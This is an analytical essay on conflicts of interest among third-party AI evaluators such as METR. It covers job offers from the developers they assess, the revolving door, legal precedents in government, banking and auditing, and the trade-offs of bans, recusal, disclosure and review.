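METR could adapt the comparison that Tabakovic and Wollmann used for patent examiners. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If it does, each team member could privately score the risk at every company before the team discusses its findings.

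In an invented example, an evaluator who has been talking to Anthropic about a job gives it a risk score of 4 out of 10 and gives the other three companies an average of 6. Her colleagues give Anthropic 5.5 and the others 6.

| Evaluator | Anthropic | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In talks with Anthropic | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Colleagues | 5.5 | 6 | −0.5 |

Her colleagues also think Anthropic is somewhat safer than its rivals, so half a point of the difference in her scores may be deserved. The remaining 1.5 points are specific to her and Anthropic. If METR had kept her scores from a previous round, it could also check whether she rated the company as favourably before the talks. If she did, she might have wanted to work there because she already thought well of it.

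One person's scores would still be weak evidence, because honest evaluators disagree. Suppose their estimates of Anthropic's acceleration typically differ from the average by 0.4, and job talks lower an estimate by 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of statistical significance, METR would need about 31 evaluators who had been in such talks, and it has about 35 staff. Several evaluation bodies could pool their records over some years, but for now only a very large effect would be detectable.

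METR could learn more from the November case by examining the work itself. The colleague who reviewed it presumably asked for changes, which METR could count with very little effort. Changes in both directions would be reassuring, but if nearly all of them made the text harsher on Anthropic, METR would have reason to suspect that the original author had been lenient. Another evaluator with the same access could also analyse the redacted evidence without being told METR's conclusion. Neither check would require Anthropic to publish its secrets.

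### Staff who came from developers

People have also moved to METR from the companies it assesses. Beth Barnes, its head, came from OpenAI and sold her equity in the company. Tom Cunningham also came from OpenAI. In September 2026 Joe Benton joined from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind.

Bak-Coleman objected to how METR handled Cunningham's move. The Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credited Cunningham with work on evaluations and infrastructure, but its conflict-of-interest checklist did not mention his recent job at OpenAI. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about interests from the past few years as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR could have met that standard by adding one sentence, with no obvious downside.

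Disclosure is a separate matter from whether Cunningham should have worked on the report. The evidence from Moody's on analysts who had worked at banks suggests his experience could have been an advantage.

Benton's move came at a more delicate time, because METR's team was already inside Anthropic in September. A new colleague straight from the company could explain what its internal measures meant and where to look for better ones. He would also have known many of the people under scrutiny. If he still held Anthropic shares, he would have failed the company's own test of independence. He could resolve that conflict by selling them, but it would be harder to give up friendships and loyalties.

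Former developer staff may find it easier to go back. Someone who has worked at OpenAI has already passed its hiring process and knows people who would recommend them. But a person who gave up a developer's pay to join METR has shown that money is not their only concern, so it is hard to guess whether former employees are more or less tempted by a developer job than colleagues who have never had one.

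### The "reasonable person" test

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on an assessment, and how those people contributed. They should then imagine publishing this and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading it.

This test is sensible, and it is broader than a list of forbidden interests because it can cover a friendship, a former job or a job offer without naming any of them. For the November assessment, METR would have to imagine a reader learning that one of the evaluators had been negotiating with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that their work was then checked. Most readers would probably trust the report a little less than if nobody had been in talks. Whether they would trust it materially less would depend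 on whether the evaluator had drawn a few graphs or chosen the central estimate.

The test is weak because METR's own staff have to imagine how others would react. They know the person with the conflict and probably think them honest, and they work in a field where nearly everyone has friends at a developer. Things that seem ordinary to them may surprise an accountant or a judge. METR could reduce this problem by showing some outsiders an anonymous description of the conflict and asking for their reactions. The test also can't detect a hope that nobody writes down.

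METR has acknowledged some influences unrelated to job offers. It said in the Frontier Risk Report that working relationships with the companies had shaped some of its judgement calls, even though it had more editorial independence than in earlier projects. In November, it also said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator who never wanted to work for Anthropic could be lenient for either reason. A study of job moves might therefore find no difference in leniency between evaluators who left and those who stayed, because the same pressures had affected both groups.

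### Two critics of METR's independence

The harshest criticism appeared a month before Anthropic announced the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, answered with a flat no. Gyges began with METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Professional rules would generally treat accountants as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges thought this standard would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

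The comparison with accountants fairly describes how far METR falls short of an established profession. But accountancy firms can choose a replacement for a conflicted auditor from thousands of others. If METR applied the same rule, it might have nobody left who understood the evidence, and the public would get a more independent but less informative report. Gyges also suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would cost much less than replacing its staff, and would answer the objection that METR currently judges for itself what a reasonable person would think.

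Gyges also argued that free tokens are worth as much as cash, and that METR gets them from the companies it assesses. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. Both can be true, since free tokens don't pay salaries, but METR would need a lot of money to replace them, so its operations depend on them to some degree. Gyges pointed out that several prominent METR employees previously held senior roles at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. An evaluator in this network could hope to please a grant-maker as well as a developer, so counting only moves to Anthropic would understate the range of her career incentives.

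Some of Gyges's predictions now look wrong. METR would hardly have published the October and November reviews if it were incapable of standing up to Anthropic. Gyges's objections about numbers and power have held up better. Two and a half people cannot observe much of what several thousand employees do. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Gyges replied that a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and it canceled one of the planned checks in the autumn.

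On 28 November, Bak-Coleman made a broader argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which mapped the links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation bodies that includes METR. He found that people moved freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. To show how this might look from outside, he asked readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity funded by their investors paid for the inspectors.

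He anticipated the reply that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds, and said that individual intentions were irrelevant. In his view, the public has to be able to see the evaluators as free from undue influence, and METR's own test is much the same. This is a good argument about trust but a much weaker reason to doubt a particular finding, because a map of connections would look almost identical whether the evaluators were lenient, severe or right. In a field this small, nearly anyone competent to assess Anthropic would appear on the map.

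Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would remove METR's reason to fear exclusion and address much of Gyges's objection, but it would not stop Anthropic from offering jobs to METR's staff.

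## Rules on job talks, disclosure and waiting periods

Suppose an evaluator is four weeks into an eight-week assessment when the developer offers her a job. She says she is interested, finishes the assessment, and starts at the developer a month later. Lawmakers addressed this situation for officials, bank examiners, auditors and rating analysts long before anyone tested AI models. Some of their rules would take her off the assessment, some would delay the new job, and others would place requirements on the organisation she left instead of on her.

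### Job talks during the assessment

If she worked for the US government, at CAISI for example, she might commit a crime by finishing the work. Section 208 of the federal criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, restricts what executive branch employees may work on. According to the Office of Government Ethics in *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994), they may not participate personally and substantially in a government matter that will affect their own financial interests, or those of certain others with whom they have ties.

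A company she is negotiating with for a job counts as one of those ties, so the law treats the developer's financial interests as if they were hers. The Justice Management Division of the US Justice Department told staff that the remedy is disqualification, and that an employee may have to step aside even before negotiations begin. Sending a CV can be enough, as can expressing interest when a company approaches her. Our evaluator would therefore have to stop in week four. If she had sent the developer her CV in week two, she would probably have had to stop then. If she had turned the offer down at once, she could have carried on.

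The law applies only if the matter would have a direct and predictable effect on the company's finances. A lawyer might argue that a confidential, voluntary test has no such effect, since CAISI cannot block a release. This argument seems weak if the developer is waiting for the result before launching the model, but stronger if the model is already on sale.

The official's agency can waive the rule in writing if it thinks the interest is too small to affect her work. The maximum penalty for breaking the rule is a year in prison, or five years if she broke it wilfully. Prosecutions are rare. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, which collects data on federal enforcement, listed only two under this section for the 2026 fiscal year when the year was nearly over. Officials may mostly obey the rule, or prosecutors may seldom learn about job talks that break it.

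The best-known offender is Darleen Druyun, an Air Force procurement official. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, her case focused attention on federal employees' financial conflicts. In 2002 she discussed a job at Boeing while negotiating with the company over a lease of tanker aircraft. She at first denied that the job talks had affected her decisions, but later admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing. A judge sentenced her to nine months in prison. Her first denial is a reason not to rely on evaluators' own opinions of whether a job offer has influenced them.

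### Starting work a month later

Section 208 does not stop an official from taking the job. Section 207, in the same chapter of the code, *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012), restricts former officials, but mainly in what they may say to the government. Our evaluator could never contact the government on the developer's behalf to influence the assessment she had worked on. If she had been senior enough, then for a year she also could not contact her old agency on the developer's behalf about any official business. She could still start at the developer after a month and, from her first day, help colleagues draft their reply to CAISI's questions.

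Bank examiners face a stricter rule. Under a law that Congress passed in 2004, a senior examiner may not take pay from a bank she has examined, or from the company that owns it, for a year after she leaves the regulator. The ban covers consulting as well as employment, but she may immediately join a bank she has not examined. An examiner who breaks the rule risks a fine of up to $250,000 and exclusion from banking for up to five years.

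This ban applies only to someone who had broad, continuing responsibility for the bank during at least two of her last twelve months in the job. A similar ban for AI evaluators would probably cover someone who led an eleven-week assessment like METR's at Anthropic. Our evaluator's eight weeks would fall a few days short, and many tests of new models are much shorter. The ban would need to depend on a person's influence over the report, because someone can choose the decisive test in a single week.

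In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules apply to civil servants, including testers at the AI Security Institute. Our evaluator would have to apply for permission before accepting the job, because she had dealt with the company officially in the previous two years. Her department could approve the move, make her wait, or allow it on condition that she did not lobby the government or use confidential information. She could start after a month only if the department agreed.

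The British approach is more flexible than a fixed ban, since a department can impose a longer wait on someone who led an assessment than on someone who fixed the software. It is also easier for officials to ignore, because a department has little power over them once they have left. An advisory committee reviewed the most senior appointments until October 2025, when the government abolished it and gave its work on civil servants to the Civil Service Commission.

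### Rules that apply to the old employer

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts the audit firm that loses the employee. The firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. A company that wants to keep its auditor therefore has to wait before appointing a former member of the audit team to one of these posts.

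If AI had the same rule, our evaluator could finish the assessment and start an ordinary research job at the developer a month later. But if the developer made her head of safety, with responsibility for its risk reports, her former employer could not assess the company for a year. A listed company that loses its auditor can hire another large accounting firm, but few organisations can evaluate frontier AI. A developer that wanted to avoid METR's scrutiny could block it from assessing the company for a year by hiring one of its staff into a senior post, and the public would lose one of the few evaluators able to do the work.

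A rule like the look-back review in the Dodd-Frank Act would let an AI evaluator finish an evaluation and then join the developer. When a former employee of a credit rating agency joins a company she helped rate within the previous year, the agency must examine whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating, and revise it if necessary. The agency must also report many such moves to the SEC.

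In our example, the evaluation body would begin its review when she started at the developer, a month after she finished the report. If the review took another month, a model released on the day she finished would have been in use for two months by the time anyone corrected the report. A late correction is more useful for a ten-year bond than for an AI model that its developer may replace within the year. An evaluation body could avoid most of the delay by starting the review when it learned of the offer.

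### What AI evaluators ask of themselves

Section 208 and the British rules apply to government staff. For METR, Apollo Research and other private evaluation bodies, the nearest thing to a common rule is AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio among the forum's eight founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as access, resources, freedom to analyse the results, and transparent methods.

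One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman calls this a glaring loophole. Our evaluator could truthfully answer "No" in week four, when the offer arrived, and in week eight, when she was about to resign. Someone who had left the developer a week before the assessment, or a consultant who had just finished a contract there, could also answer "No". Bak-Coleman gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating an OpenAI model.

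Bak-Coleman is right about the employment question, but a general clause in the standard also requires evaluators to clearly disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which plainly include a job offer from the company under test. An evaluator with such an offer could therefore answer the question correctly and still break the standard if nobody mentioned the offer elsewhere in the report. METR seems to have read the standard this way in its November assessment of Anthropic, where it answered "No" and separately disclosed a team member's job talks. Bak-Coleman overstates the problem when he writes that someone with a pending offer could "still be considered independent", at least if she hasn't disclosed it.

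The general clause is the forum's best defence of the narrow question, but the question is still a poor one. People use checklists because they forget things, or persuade themselves that something is irrelevant. Someone who answers "No" to the only question about employment may well think they have nothing more to disclose about it. The forum could fix this by asking about jobs and consulting in the past four years, the period that *PNAS* uses for competing interests, and about any job talks since the assessment was agreed. The extra question would add little to the length of AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman points out has around 19 pages, compared with about one for the medical journal editors' policy on conflicts.

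Even a disclosure clause that asked a better question would not stop our evaluator from finishing the report or starting the job. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to develop AEF-1, likewise promises to disclose its funding and other potential conflicts. It also refuses funding that depends on the results and does not let developers control its work. These rules are sensible protection against pressure on the organisation, but they would do little about a job offer to one of its staff.

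Apollo Research goes further by removing anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in a company from that company's evaluation. The published wording does not mention job offers. Most people would see an offer that includes a large grant of shares as a financial interest, and American law treats the negotiations alone as enough to create one. But a manager could read the phrase as covering only shares that someone already owns. Adding a sentence on whether job offers count would remove the ambiguity.

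### Waiting periods for a new profession

Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to adopt public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, without specifying how long the periods should be. Our evaluator would then have to wait longer than a month. They accept that a long wait could leave too few qualified people. As a compromise, they would let someone who has recently left a developer work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, while somebody else leads it. The subcontractor might still run the audit in practice, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would help prevent this.

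That compromise is for people arriving from developers. A similar one could work for people leaving to join them, if the developer hired our evaluator at once but kept her away from outside assessments for a year. This would matter because Anthropic's advertised alignment job includes coordinating with outside evaluators. It would be harder to stop her from informally advising colleagues on what her old team looks for.

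A public register could also help firms encourage leniency. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a firm can reward leniency because later experts see whom it hires, and a register would make those hires easier to see. The extra harm is probably small, because people in a field this size already know who has moved where. Researchers and journalists, who know less, would gain more from a register.

A private evaluation body may be unable to impose a waiting period by itself. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from taking another job, and METR is in Berkeley. If METR's contracts banned moves to a developer for a year, an evaluator could probably ignore the ban. A legislature could create a waiting period, as Congress did for bank examiners. A rule like the one for auditors might also be enforceable, because it limits which developers the former employer may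 assess and leaves the individual free to take the job.

Illinois could set an important precedent with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who owns no shares in a developer and receives no fee that depends on the result could still be waiting for a job offer from that developer. The audit requirement will address this conflict only if its standard of independence covers job talks. If it does, the state will also need to decide whether job talks begin with a signed offer, a CV or an informal conversation at a conference.

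### What restrictions have changed

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that enforcement rose among SEC attorneys after the agency lost its exemption from section 207's one-year rule on contact. This is the best evidence that a restriction can make officials stricter. Because the rule left the attorneys free to take any job, the result supports restrictions on contact much more than it supports bans on employment.

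A ban on evaluators joining developers might weaken their incentive to be accurate. Kempf found that Moody's analysts rated more accurately when a bank job became more likely, and a rule that barred them from joining any bank would presumably have removed this incentive.

The effect of the auditors' cooling-off rule is harder to measure because the rule came in with the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also created the PCAOB and made executives certify their companies' accounts. If audits improved after 2002, any of these changes could be the reason. Comparing companies that hired their auditors with companies that didn't would not help, because a company that accepts a year's delay to hire a particular person is unlikely to be typical. The SEC's loss of its exemption in 2013 allows a cleaner test, because it changed the rule for some attorneys and not for others in the same agency.

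A legislature could learn how a waiting period affects evaluations by introducing it in stages. For example, the rule might apply first to evaluators who worked on models above a certain size, and to all other evaluators two years later. During those two years, researchers could compare the two groups' reports, provided that the evaluation bodies kept the drafts and recorded who wrote them.

### Bans and higher pay

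In the earlier model, an evaluator's chances of a better job were split equally between the developer under test and a rival that doesn't mind strict reports. A strict report displayed her skill, which raised her chance of an offer by 3 percentage points at each company, but it also offended the developer, which lowered her chance there by 5 points. Each point was worth $6,000 a year. The table shows how different rules would change those incentives, averaged over four years.

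| Rule | Reward for skill | Cost of offence | Net value of a strict report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $36,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| One-year ban on joining the tested developer | $31,500 | $22,500 | $9,000 |
| Permanent ban on joining the tested developer | $18,000 | $0 | $18,000 |
| Permanent ban on joining either company | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Evaluator's salary raised from $300,000 to $500,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |

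The narrow permanent ban works best here because it excludes only the employer that would punish an evaluator for being strict. The broad ban also removes the penalty for offending that employer, but it takes away every career reward for doing the job well, which leaves only her conscience and her current employer to motivate her.

In practice, a ban on joining developers that a person has evaluated could easily become a ban on joining any frontier developer. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four developers, and someone who had worked on all four assessments could not join any of those companies under such a ban. An evaluation body could limit the problem by assigning each evaluator to only one or two companies, but it would lose some of the benefit of having the same person compare them all.

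If the tested developer is the evaluator's only possible employer, a broad ban looks better. With no rule, a strict report costs her $24,000 a year. A permanent ban removes that cost, but a one-year ban only reduces it to $18,000, because she still spends three of the four years at the developer. A one-year ban would have a larger effect if the developer refused to hold the job open. The case for a ban is therefore strongest where strictness mainly offends potential employers, as it may have done for patent examiners, and weakest where it mainly shows them a person's skill, as it seems to have done for SEC trial lawyers.

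Any ban may also discourage people from becoming evaluators. Someone choosing between METR and a developer may see a 50% chance that she will want to move to the developer after three years. If a ban would delay that move by a year and lose her $600,000 in extra pay, its expected cost to her is $300,000, or $100,000 for each year before the move. For someone earning $300,000 a year, that is like a pay cut of a third. METR already struggles to find candidates, and those with the best outside prospects would have the most to lose. A ban wouldn't affect people who never intended to join a developer, so it might leave evaluation bodies with staff who are more independent but think more alike.

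Higher pay, by contrast, makes the job more attractive and gives evaluators a reason to stay, and those who stay don't take their knowledge of the tests to a developer. But, as in the earlier model, it weakens the incentive to be lenient without reversing it. It is also expensive, since an extra $200,000 for each of METR's 35 staff would cost $7 million a year. Developers could respond by offering larger grants of shares.

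### Recusal, disclosure and review

Recusal leaves evaluators free to change jobs, so it preserves most of the reward for displaying skill. However, it takes effect only once an evaluator has something to declare. Our evaluator would leave the assessment in week four, but she might have been hoping for the offer since week one, when she helped choose the tests. Her replacement should therefore check the earlier choices as well as finish the remaining work.

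Recusal also gives the developer a way to remove a troublesome evaluator. If its staff notice in week four that one evaluator keeps asking for awkward data, they can offer her a job. The American rule protects against this only if she refuses. A developer could promise in its access agreement not to discuss jobs with anyone on the assessment until the report is out, though its lawyers would have to check that this complied with competition law. The promise would also spare the evaluator from having to make a career decision while working on the report.

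A small team might not be able to replace an evaluator who has a job offer. Bak-Coleman mentions a compromise from medicine, where the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with a relevant tie discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. The evaluator could explain her data and answer questions while her colleagues chose the central estimate and the wording. She would still influence them, but the team would keep her knowledge, and people without an offer would make the decisions that depend most on judgement.

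Disclosure takes little effort and does not deter recruits, but readers need to know how to use it. If one evaluator in four would soften a report after receiving an offer, a reader who learns of an offer still can't tell whether that particular report was softened or how much to correct for it, especially when the developer has redacted the evidence. Disclosure is more useful inside the evaluation body, where a manager who hears about an offer the day it arrives can still reassign the work. Evaluators who might lose an interesting assignment by disclosing job talks have a reason to keep quiet, so managers should treat such talks as ordinary, not as misconduct.

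Reviewing the evaluator's work preserves the reward for skill, since a careful report should survive the review. It also reduces the benefit of leniency if the reviewer can correct the report, but it works less well as a threat. In the one-employer example, a lenient report is worth $96,000 to the evaluator over four years. If a reviewer would detect the leniency one time in five, the evaluator would have to lose at least $480,000 when caught to offset that gain. The rating agencies' look-back rule can change the rating, but it imposes no such penalty on the analyst, and a developer that liked the lenient report is unlikely to take away the evaluator's job.

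The reviewer must therefore be able to correct the report before anyone relies on it. For that, the evaluation body must hear about the offer in week four and have kept the evaluator's notes, her test results and a list of the tests she decided not to run. The reviewer could then rerun the most important test and question her choices. If she had written that a model failing nine times in ten "cannot do the task reliably", the reviewer could add that it sometimes succeeds.
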